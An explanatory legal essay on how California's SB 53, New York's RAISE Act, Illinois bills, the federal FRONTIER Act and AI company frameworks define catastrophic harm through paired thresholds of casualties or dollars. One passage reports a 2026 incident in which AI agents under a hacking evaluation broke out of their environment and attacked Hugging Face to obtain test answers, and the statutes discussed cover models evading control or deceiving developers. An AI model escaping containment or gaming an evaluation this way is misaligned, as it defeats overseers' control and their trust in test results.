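# Deaths and dollars in one threshold: how AI laws and safety frameworks define catastrophic harm

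## How a harm threshold with two measures works

Several recent laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to dangers above a certain size, which they define with a paired threshold. A danger meets the threshold if it involves either a set number of casualties or a set dollar amount of damage. Depending on the law, the casualty count includes only the dead or also the seriously injured. Some AI companies use similar thresholds in their own safety policies.

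California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, contains an influential example of a harm threshold with two measures. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says the act has since inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois (Ziosi, 2026).

The Act's central term is "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the Act's text, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things.

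### The clauses one at a time

The definition describes a risk, so it can apply even if nobody has died. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion set only how severe the harm would have to be. How likely it must be depends on the words "foreseeable" and "material", which the Act doesn't define, so there is no percentage above which a danger counts. Suppose one model gives an attacker a 1 in 100 chance of killing 600 people, while a fault in another model is certain to kill 10. The fault has the higher expected toll, at 10 deaths compared with 6, but only the attack can reach the casualty measure.

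The risk must come from the development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Because the list includes storage and use, a model can pose a catastrophic risk under the Act even if no customer has ever used it.

Material contribution is a looser test than sole cause. A person who releases a pathogen remains the main cause of the deaths, but a developer whose model gave help that mattered has contributed. The clause excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general type. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model itself added nothing material. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's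 *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, explains the reasoning by tying the definition to marginal risk, which is the danger these models add to the dangers society already accepts from tools such as search engines.

"More than 50" means at least 51, and the count combines deaths and serious injuries, so one death and 50 serious injuries meet the casualty measure just as 51 deaths do. Summaries often leave out the injuries. The committee's own synopsis and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* both shorten the measure to 50 deaths. What counts as a "serious" injury is disputed separately.

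Under the damage measure, property may be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. Business interruption, meaning income or output lost because operations stop, is harder to judge. If a cyberattack ruins $300 million of equipment and idles factories that would have produced $900 million of goods, the losses total $1.2 billion, but the attack passes the damage measure only if the lost output counts as loss of property.

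Deaths can be just as hard to count. When a long power cut kills people in overheated homes, their death certificates may list heart failure as the cause. Statisticians then estimate excess deaths, the number of deaths above what was expected for the period.

All of the harm must come from a single incident, so losses from separate incidents are not added together. Thirty unrelated thefts of $50 million each total $1.5 billion, but none of them meets the threshold. The Act does not define where one incident ends and the next begins, so people could disagree about whether malicious software that spreads through a thousand companies in a month counts as one incident or many.

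Finally, the model must have done something on the Act's list:

- It gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (CBRN, for short).
- It acted without meaningful human oversight, and what it did was a cyberattack or would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

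A criminal who directs a model through every step of a cyberattack is supplying human supervision, so the attack falls outside the second item on this list, and no other item clearly covers it. Read literally, the definition would not cover the attack even if it caused $5 billion in damage.

### Either measure, never the sum

Put compactly, with C for the people killed or seriously injured and D for the property damage, the size test is

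C > 50 or D > $1 billion,

and the listed conduct has to be present as well. The four invented cases below show how the parts combine. Each is a single incident, and in each the model made a material contribution.

| Case | Killed or seriously injured | Property damage | Listed conduct? | Large enough and of the right kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acting alone steals from banks | 0 | $1.01 billion | Yes | Yes |
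| Attackers release a nerve agent made with a model's expert help | 51 | $20 million | Yes | Yes |
| Model acting alone attacks a power grid | 40 (all killed) | $900 million | Yes | No |
| Engineers rely on a model's faulty calculation and a dam fails | 200 | $2 billion | No | No |

The grid attack does not qualify, because its 40 deaths are below the threshold of 51 and its $900 million in damage is below the threshold of $1 billion. The Act does not combine the two measures. The bank theft does qualify, although the grid attack killed 40 more people and did $110 million less damage. To hold that the theft was the worse event, one would have to value each of those deaths at less than $2.75 million ($110 million ÷ 40).

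The ranking is the same if we divide each incident's casualties and damage by the Act's own figures and add the results. The grid attack scores 1.7, with 0.8 for casualties (40 of 50) and 0.9 for damage ($900 million of $1 billion). The theft scores 1.01, all of it from damage. The highest score possible without crossing the threshold is 2.0, for an incident with exactly 50 casualties and exactly $1 billion of damage.

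A rule that added the measures would close this gap, but it would need a rate for converting casualties into dollars. Economists commonly use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the sum people would together pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. SB 53 has an implied exchange rate of $20 million per casualty ($1 billion ÷ 50). Nobody applying the Act has to use this rate, so an official can decide whether an incident qualifies without putting a price on anyone's life. The drafters do not seem to have tried to keep the rate constant. An earlier version of the bill, recorded by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, paired the same $1 billion with more than 100 deaths, which implies a rate of $10 million per death.

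How much the gap matters depends on when someone applies the test. Before an event, analysts can only estimate a range of outcomes. If a developer's analysts expect a grid attack to kill 40 people but think 80 deaths quite possible, the risk of passing 50 may well be foreseeable and material, and the scenario belongs in their assessment. After the event, the deaths can be counted, and a toll of 40 falls short of the 50-death threshold.

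### Why a drafter would want both

The list of conduct suggests why the threshold has two measures. Theft and extortion cause financial losses, while murder and CBRN weapons mainly cause deaths. A cyberattack could do either. The committee's analysis mentions attacks on power grids, which could cost businesses a week's trade or kill patients on a hospital ward.

Each measure covers a case in the table that the other does not. A threshold based only on casualties would exclude the bank theft, even if the loss were $50 billion, because the theft has no casualties. A threshold based only on damage would exclude the nerve agent case, which leaves 51 people dead but causes only $20 million in property damage. Requiring both measures would exclude both cases and cover only disasters that kill many people and also cause a great deal of damage.

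The remaining option is a single dollar total that includes a value for each death. To reach $1 billion, the nerve agent attack would then need $980 million from its 51 deaths, or about $19.2 million for each. Whether the attack counted as catastrophic would depend on which VSL the drafter had picked. Two plain numbers joined by "or" avoid that problem but leave the gap that the grid attack falls into.

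### What the definition sets in motion

Most of the duties that depend on the definition apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. By default, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months. These duties led to a public complaint in September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed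 to publish, including for loss of control.

Under SB 53, a company may train and release a model that poses a catastrophic risk, provided that it describes how it handles the risk and then does what it described. According to the committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would by contrast have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The figures in SB 53 determine which risks a company has to write about, not what level of risk California accepts.

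The Act sets civil penalties of at most $1 million per violation for companies that fail to publish or report, make misleading statements, or break their own frameworks. These penalties don't cover causing a catastrophe, so Brookings seems to go too far in describing the standard as a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate.

The definition also governs part of the duty to report "critical safety incidents". A frontier developer of any size has 15 days to report one to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. There are four types:

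- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

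The reporting rules treat injuries and property damage very differently. A single injury makes a loss of control reportable. Property damage has no such lower threshold, so $900 million of it would not have to be reported if nobody was hurt and the model did not use deception. The grid attack in the table would probably be reportable, but only because a model out of its developer's control had killed someone.

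An incident in July 2026 tested these provisions. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models in a closed environment when agents built on them broke out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. This appeared to be both an autonomous cyberattack and an escape from control, two of the three kinds of conduct on the Act's list. But Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four reportable types require actual harm, and that the attack caused limited monetary harm and no physical injury. The fourth type is deception, and they thought its hardest element to satisfy was materially increased catastrophic risk. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official of the Office of Emergency Services, likewise said that the hack "did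 not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena object that a report due only after mass harm gives a government little information it does not already have. They have a point, but it applies more to where the legislature used the threshold than to the threshold itself. A high bar makes sense for deciding which dangers a company must plan for, but using it to trigger a short notice to a state office excludes the near misses from which officials could learn most. OpenAI itself now wants the law to go further. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes its request that California require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents such as computer break-ins, even if no deaths or financial losses have yet been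 counted.

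## The figures in laws, bills and company frameworks

California legislators considered two other definitions before settling on 50 people and $1 billion in SB 53. New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026 and considered SB 3444, which would have protected AI companies from lawsuits. In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte has introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set federal rules.

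The table lists these texts by date. Wherever a text gives a number of people, that number includes the seriously injured as well as the dead. The second-to-last column gives the implied exchange rate in dollars per casualty.

| Text | Date | Casualty measure | Damage measure | Implied exchange rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | August 2024 | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million | None | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
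| RAISE Act, New York, as passed | June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | $10 million | Signed December 2025, since replaced |
| SB 53, California, draft | July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | $10 million | Amended September 2025 |
| SB 53, California, as enacted | September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 3444, Illinois | February 2026 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | $10 million | Back in committee since May 2026 |
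| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, US House (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million | Introduced |

Every text since 2025 sets the damage threshold at $1 billion. Only the casualty threshold has changed, and halving it doubled the implied dollar equivalent of each casualty.

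### From "mass casualties" to 50 people

An early draft of SB 1047 set a separate measure for each danger instead of pairing deaths and dollars in one threshold, according to *SB 1047*, an analysis of that draft by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. CBRN weapons had to cause mass casualties. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by a model acting on its own each had to do at least $500 million of damage. A cyberattack that killed 300 hospital patients but did only $50 million of damage would have fallen short of the cyberattack measure, and could have counted only under a catch-all item for other threats of comparable severity.

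Legislators changed the measure for cyberattacks before they passed the bill. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered cyberattacks and autonomous crimes that caused either mass casualties or $500 million of damage. For weapons, it still counted only casualties. A radiological device that hurt nobody but made a port unusable, at a cost of $5 billion, would not have met the weapons clause, though it might have qualified under a final clause on "other grave harms" of comparable severity. SB 53 later accepted either measure for every kind of conduct on its list, so the same device would qualify if the cost counted as property damage.

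SB 1047's definitions gave no number for "mass casualties", so the bill had no implied exchange rate. If a court had read the phrase as 50 people, the rate would have been $10 million per casualty ($500 million ÷ 50). At 1,000 people, it would have been $500,000.

From 2026, the bill would have raised its $500 million threshold every year in line with California's consumer prices. None of the later definitions, including SB 53's, has such an adjustment. Inflation will therefore make SB 53's damage threshold easier to meet without changing its casualty threshold. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys today, and the implied exchange rate will have fallen from $20 million to about $14.9 million in today's money.

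SB 53 and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) include ways to update other thresholds, but not the harm figures. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology recommends changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The *FRONTIER Act* would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending on AI, taking inflation into account.

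In July 2025, SB 53's casualty threshold was more than 100 people. By the 5 September version, it was more than 50. The lower figure widened the definition of catastrophic harm, but another change narrowed it. The July text, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set it out, covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the enacted text covers only a single incident. Suppose one group uses a model to plan four nerve agent attacks over a month, and each attack kills 30 people. Under the July text, the attacks could be counted together as one scheme with 120 deaths, which is above the threshold. Under the enacted text, each attack may count as a separate incident with 30 deaths, which is below it.

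The July text also covered a model that would "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted version dropped assistance, so an attack that a criminal directs step by step now seems to fall outside it. The FRONTIER Act would restore some of that coverage by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons a model might help someone build or release.

### One figure, copied

New York's bill set its thresholds at 100 casualties and $1 billion when it was introduced in March 2025, according to the State Senate's printed text. The legislature passed it with those figures on 12 June, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of its text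 with California's law. The compromise replaced much of the original text with California's wording and lowered the casualty figure to 50. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

The lower figure did not make New York's law stricter overall. The version the legislature first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the ban with duties to publish and report, and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

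The amendment also changed the reporting rules. The 2025 version required a report within 72 hours if, for example, a model acted on its own in a way that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The amended law follows California, where loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape like the one that ended in the attack on Hugging Face would have been much more likely to be reportable under the 2025 version, even though that version had the higher casualty figure.

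Illinois used the same template. The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026 and the House by 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. The text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms the similarity, down to the list of crimes. Illinois added a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028.

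The FRONTIER Act keeps the same two figures and, like the state laws, does not count a fall in share prices as damage. Unlike the state laws, it counts loss of control of a model and theft of its weights as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt. It also calls for weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk.

Three state laws and a federal bill agree on 50 people and $1 billion, but this is weak evidence that the figures are right, because the four texts don't appear to be independent. New York adopted its figure along with California's wording during a negotiation over a veto, and Illinois and the federal bill use nearly the same wording. The agreement is still useful because a company can assess one set of dangers for every state.

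The earlier figure of 100 spread in a similar way. It appeared in the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 3444 and the July draft of SB 53. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly also used it, pairing more than 100 people with more than $1 billion.

### The missing explanation

Published reasons for any of these figures are hard to find. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with 16 findings on why the state needs the law. They list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as dangers, and support reporting rules and sparing smaller companies. None of them gives a reason for setting the threshold at 50 people or $1 billion. The Assembly committee's summaries of the bill repeat the figures without justifying them.

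The cut from 100 to 50 is especially puzzling because it widened the bill to cover harms that the July text left out. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the main changes since its previous hearing and presented them as ways of narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators had dropped independent audits, raised the revenue at which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The casualty figure is not on the list. Legislators may have lowered it as a concession to the bill's supporters in exchange for the other changes, but that is a guess.

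When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a working group of experts, and the committee presented SB 53 as a way of carrying out the group's recommendations. The legislature's findings and the committee's summaries do not describe any analysis of past disasters or likely attacks behind the law's central numbers, though this history might lead readers to expect one.

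Round numbers can still be useful thresholds. A speed limit of 50 is just as useful even if 48 would have done as well, and a company deciding which scenarios to study can rarely tell a likely toll of 50 deaths from one of 70. But the figures are hard to revise without a stated reason for them. An official who thought $1 billion too high would have no stated purpose to judge it against, and nobody could show that inflation or new evidence had made the figure unsuitable for that purpose.

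### What the companies count

Company definitions are older than these laws, and some set much higher thresholds. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, described catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation caused directly by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, also set economic damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gave no casualty figure beyond severe harm to, or the death of, "many individuals". The 2025 version counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars.

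OpenAI's 2025 wording, "thousands" of people or "hundreds of billions" of dollars, is compatible with rates per casualty that differ by a factor of about 20. The smallest amounts that fit are 2,000 people and $200 billion, which imply $100 million per casualty, as do 5,000 people and $500 billion. But the wording doesn't tie the two amounts together. The rate is about $22 million, close to California's, with 9,000 people and $200 billion, and $450 million with 2,000 people and $900 billion.

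The size of the harms differs more clearly than the rate. On the lowest readings, OpenAI's casualty measure is 40 times California's (2,000 ÷ 50) and its damage measure is 200 times California's ($200 billion ÷ $1 billion). An attack that killed 500 people and destroyed $5 billion of property would far exceed both of California's figures but fall far short of both of OpenAI's.

OpenAI's larger definition is no longer sufficient on its own, because SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to cover catastrophic risks as the Act defines them. OpenAI has a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, which uses thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The company therefore has two definitions of very serious harm in two policies, and an event could easily meet one without meeting the other.

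Other companies have defined catastrophic harm differently. In August 2025, xAI's risk management framework singled out requests that carried a foreseeable risk of more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. Its ratio of $10 million per death matched that summer's bills, although xAI counted only deaths. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 used words rather than figures to describe the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.

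Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around capability levels, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before it could contribute to severe harm. This suits engineers, who can test for a capability but not for a death toll. But the framework doesn't define how much harm counts as severe, so outside reviewers of one of the company's safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe enough) had to supply their own definition. Two reviewers could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether a model was safe if one set the threshold for severe harm at 50 deaths and the other at 5,000.

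### Does "or" put a price on a casualty?

Many readers will object to inferring an exchange rate from a paired threshold. On their view, the threshold is two separate tests in one sentence, and dividing the figures produces a number that no legislator chose. An airline, for example, may charge extra for a bag that weighs more than 23 kilograms or measures more than 158 centimetres in total. It has one limit to protect its baggage handlers and the other to save space in the hold. Dividing the second limit by the first gives about 6.9 centimetres per kilogram, but nobody would conclude that the airline thinks a kilogram is worth 6.9 centimetres.

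California's drafting history supports this. Between July and September 2025, the exchange rate implied by SB 53 rose from $10 million to $20 million per casualty. Legislators are far more likely to have looked at the casualty threshold by itself and thought 100 was too high than to have decided over one summer that each casualty was worth twice as much.

The objection is right about what the drafters intended, but it does not settle what the law does. An airline's two limits serve different purposes, whereas SB 53 gives deaths and property losses the same name and attaches the same duties to them. A company must write about a risk that 51 people will die, and also about a risk that $1.01 billion of property will be lost. Someone who thought 51 deaths were vastly worse than a billion-dollar theft could reasonably ask why the law requires the same response to both.

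Whether or not anyone intended it, the cut to 50 made casualties count for more relative to money by raising the implied exchange rate, the number of dollars treated as equivalent to one casualty. Under the July figures, neither an attack with 60 casualties and no damage nor a theft of $600 million met the threshold. Under the enacted figures, only the attack does.

A graph shows how far the comparison goes. Put casualties on the horizontal axis and property damage on the vertical one. The incidents too small for SB 53 fill a rectangle that is 50 people wide and $1 billion high. Now imagine a different law, which converts each casualty into $20 million and asks whether the total exceeds $1 billion. The incidents too small for that law fill only the triangle below a straight line from 50 people on one axis to $1 billion on the other:

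$20 million × C + D = $1 billion

The two laws give the same result for any incident that causes only one kind of harm, but different results for incidents in the half of the rectangle above the line. The grid attack described earlier, with 40 deaths and $900 million of damage, falls there, so the imaginary law would count it and SB 53 would not.

The implied exchange rate therefore fairly describes how the law compares an incident that only harms people with one that only destroys property, but it does not set a price for each casualty. If an incident has killed 30 people and done $500 million of damage, neither a thirty-first death nor another $20 million of damage changes its status under SB 53, but a fifty-first death does.

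Even for incidents with one kind of harm, equal treatment need not mean that drafters thought the harms equally bad. They might have set the damage figure high because insurers and courts already deal with large financial losses, and the casualty figure low because nothing can compensate the dead. Or they might have worried that a lower damage figure would cover ordinary fraud. Either way, the ratio would mix a judgment about severity with a judgment about where a new law is needed. Without a published reason for the figures, nobody can separate the two judgments, which is a good reason not to quote $20 million as the value that California places on a life. It is still reasonable to ask legislators whether they would defend the comparison their figures create.

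### The same threshold as a shield

In the examples so far, meeting the threshold adds to a company's obligations, but Illinois SB 3444 would have used nearly the same words to limit a developer's liability. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime for a person. A developer would not be liable for such harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release.

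Suppose terrorists make a nerve agent with a model's help, the developer was careless but not reckless, and courts award $5 million for each person killed. If 99 people die and the property damage is small, the developer could owe up to $495 million. If 100 die, it owes nothing. The developer would therefore want to prove that the attack killed at least 100 people, while the victims' families would want to prove that it killed fewer.

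The shield could also weaken the case for safety work that reduces harm without preventing it. For example, a safeguard might cut the toll of a possible attack from 150 deaths to 80. The shield would cover the developer if 150 people died, but if 80 died the developer would face claims of $400 million (80 × $5 million). If the chance of an attack is 5%, the safeguard saves 3.5 lives on average (5% of 70) and adds $20 million to the company's expected costs, on top of the price of the safeguard itself. A company that left out a safeguard for this reason might well be reckless, and so lose its protection, but the families would have to prove that it was reckless.

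Whether a paired threshold is strict or lenient depends on whether crossing it gives a company duties or protects it from liability. If an attack kills 70 people, lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50 in a law like SB 53 brings the attack within the company's duties. In a law like SB 3444, the same change takes away the families' right to sue for carelessness. The word "or" between the two measures also favors the company under SB 3444, because a loss of $1 billion would be enough for protection even if nobody had been hurt. Some serious incidents meet neither measure, and a company can ignore these under SB 53 but would have remained liable for them under SB 3444.

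*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quoted Anat Lior of Drexel University, who said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the defendant's state of mind, whereas SB 3444 would have required proof of intent or recklessness. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because companies would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. The bill also had several easier routes to protection. For example, a developer with a similar protocol could qualify by signing an agreement that let a federal agency evaluate its models.

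OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, and Anthropic opposed it. An OpenAI spokesperson said its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. In May, the company changed its account. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces a report that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the bill's liability shield. She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards common national standards and had been silent on the shield. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now endorsed SB 315.

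The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, according to BillTrack50. Five days later its sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, became a chief co-sponsor of SB 315.

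## Which casualties and which losses count

Two laws can both use the figures of 50 people and $1 billion and still cover different events, because the totals depend on which harms count. The statutes don't define several of the words that determine this, and lawyers can read them in more than one way.

### Injuries, illnesses and delayed deaths

Because a serious injury counts the same as a death, an attack can meet the casualty measure with far fewer than 51 deaths. If a nerve agent seriously injures five people for every one it kills, nine deaths are enough, because the 45 serious injuries bring the total to 54. If only deaths counted, the same agent would have to kill 51 people, and would also seriously injure 255 others.

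OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with SB 53, refers to "greater than 50 fatalities" and does not mention injuries. The difference may have no legal effect, because the figure is only one example of severe harm and OpenAI presents the document as covering catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. But an analyst who used that figure alone would leave out the attack with nine deaths.

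Counting deaths and injuries equally means that a developer assessing a model doesn't have to predict which victims would die. Whether a poisoned person dies or survives with lasting damage can depend on how quickly an ambulance arrives, which the developer cannot predict. But a broken leg may then count as much as a death, whereas government economists usually give a nonfatal injury only a fraction of that weight.

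SB 53, Illinois's SB 315, the FRONTIER Act and New York's codified AI law (the New York State Senate's *Definitions*, 2026) do not define "serious injury". New York's Insurance Law does, for lawsuits over car accidents, and it includes any fracture. Nothing makes that definition apply to AI, but it shows how broadly the phrase can be defined. Suppose a model acting alone attacks a subway's signals and leaves 51 passengers with broken wrists. The attack meets the casualty measure if fractures count as serious injuries, but none of the 51 passengers count if the injuries must be life-threatening.

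It is unclear whether psychological harm counts. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the definition of catastrophic risk refers to "serious injury", the reporting rule for loss of control to "bodily injury", and the rule on 24-hour warnings to "serious physical injury". Only the first phrase lacks "bodily" or "physical". Lawyers usually assume that a legislature means something different when it changes its words, so "serious injury" could include trauma. But "injury" could also take its meaning from the word "death" beside it and refer only to the body. The answer would decide whether the definition covers a case in which an unsupervised model steals the therapy records of 60 people, extorts small sums from them and leaves all 60 with severe trauma. The clause on autonomous crimes in SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier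 Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), was more specific and referred to "great bodily injury".

Illness should be easier to include, because biological weapons harm people by making them ill. If "injury" excluded disease, only the deaths would count in one of SB 53's main scenarios.

Some deaths come years later. If a radiological device exposed 10,000 people to a dose that raised each person's chance of a fatal cancer by one percentage point, analysts would expect 100 extra deaths over several decades. The definition sets no time limit, and a risk assessment needs only an estimate, so a developer should count those deaths, even though doctors could rarely tell after a real attack which cancers the radiation had caused. The text also leaves unclear whether a dangerous dose counts as a serious injury on the day a person receives it.

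SB 53's list of crimes excludes some deaths, however many there are. For example, a model running a chemical plant without supervision might recklessly ignore a pressure alarm and kill 120 workers. A human manager who did this would usually be guilty of manslaughter, but SB 53 lists only murder, not manslaughter. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), covered any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The 120 deaths could therefore have counted in New York, even though its casualty threshold was higher at the time.

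### Damage, loss and property

SB 53, New York's amended law and Illinois's SB 315 all count "damage to, or loss of, property". The words "loss of" cover theft, since stolen money is usually undamaged. The law firm Latham & Watkins keeps the full phrase in its briefing *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine shortened it to "property damage", which taken literally would exclude stolen money, even though theft is one of the crimes the laws list.

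The FRONTIER Act's bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives uses the same phrase, defining property to include tangible and intangible property but not "the loss of value of equity". Like the exclusion in the state laws, this exclusion covers a fall in share prices but not the theft of shares. If a model moved $1.2 billion of shares out of people's brokerage accounts, the owners would have lost property. The exclusion does not mention bonds, so one could argue that a fall in the value of a power company's debt counts as damage to intangible property.

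The first version of the RAISE Act counted "damages to rights in money or property" and had no exclusion for share prices. In Illinois, HB 3506 used nearly the same phrase, according to the General Assembly, but SB 3444 left out "money". Since money is ordinarily a kind of property, the omission probably changed little.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* refers to "economic damage" without defining it. This is the broadest of the phrases because it naturally includes lost production. The framework still matters alongside the newer document because OpenAI (2026) calls it the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks.

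A hypothetical attack shows how much these differences matter. A model acting without supervision breaks into a regional power company's control systems and cuts off the electricity for three days. It also copies trade secrets from factories on the network, and the power company pays a ransom. Nobody is seriously hurt. The table's figure for lost output excludes production that businesses make up later.

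| Loss | Amount | "Damage to, or loss of, property" (SB 53, FRONTIER Act) | "Damages to rights in money or property" (first RAISE Act) | "Economic damage" (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrecked equipment | $240 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spoiled food and medicine | $310 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ransom | $60 million | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Stolen data (trade secrets) | $450 million | Arguable | Yes | Arguable |
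| Lost output | $1.9 billion | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| Fall in share prices | $3 billion | No | Arguable | Arguable |
| **Total of "yes" items** | | **$610 million** | **$1.06 billion** | **$2.45 billion** |
| **Total with arguable items** | | **$2.96 billion** | **$5.96 billion** | **$5.96 billion** |

Under SB 53, the losses that plainly count are $390 million short of the threshold. Adding either arguable item would push the total past it, to $1.06 billion with the stolen data or $2.51 billion with the lost output. The first RAISE Act would have covered the attack even without the arguable items. SB 1047 would have too, because the equipment and spoiled goods alone come to $550 million and the bill required only $500 million of "damage" before inflation adjustments. Under OpenAI's phrase, the losses that plainly count come to $2.45 billion, the largest such total, but that is only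 about 1% of $200 billion, the lowest reading of the company's "hundreds of billions".

Whether stolen data counts under SB 53 is arguable, because a thief who copies a trade secret leaves the original in place. The owner still has the information but has lost the exclusive use that made it valuable. The RAISE Act's word "rights" fits that loss well. SB 53 probably covers it too, since intangible property can hardly be damaged in any other way.

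It is harder to say whether lost output counts. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally, in keeping with its purposes, and the exclusion for share prices suggests that legislators expected some other purely financial losses to count. But a factory does not own sales it has not yet made, and "loss of property" is an odd description of three days without production. The narrower reading, which excludes lost output, seems more natural. It would put the attack's losses at $1.06 billion if the data counts.

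With a margin that small, whether the attack qualifies can depend on how the equipment is valued. The equipment might cost $240 million to replace but have been worth only $100 million after years of use. At the lower value, the total falls to $920 million and the attack no longer qualifies. SB 53 does not specify which value to use.

Ransom payments and falls in share prices, two of the arguable items under "economic damage", raise a different problem because counting them could overstate society's losses. A ransom moves money from a victim to a criminal, so an economist adding up those losses might leave it out. Share prices fall partly because investors expect repair bills and lost sales, so counting the drop as well would count some losses twice.

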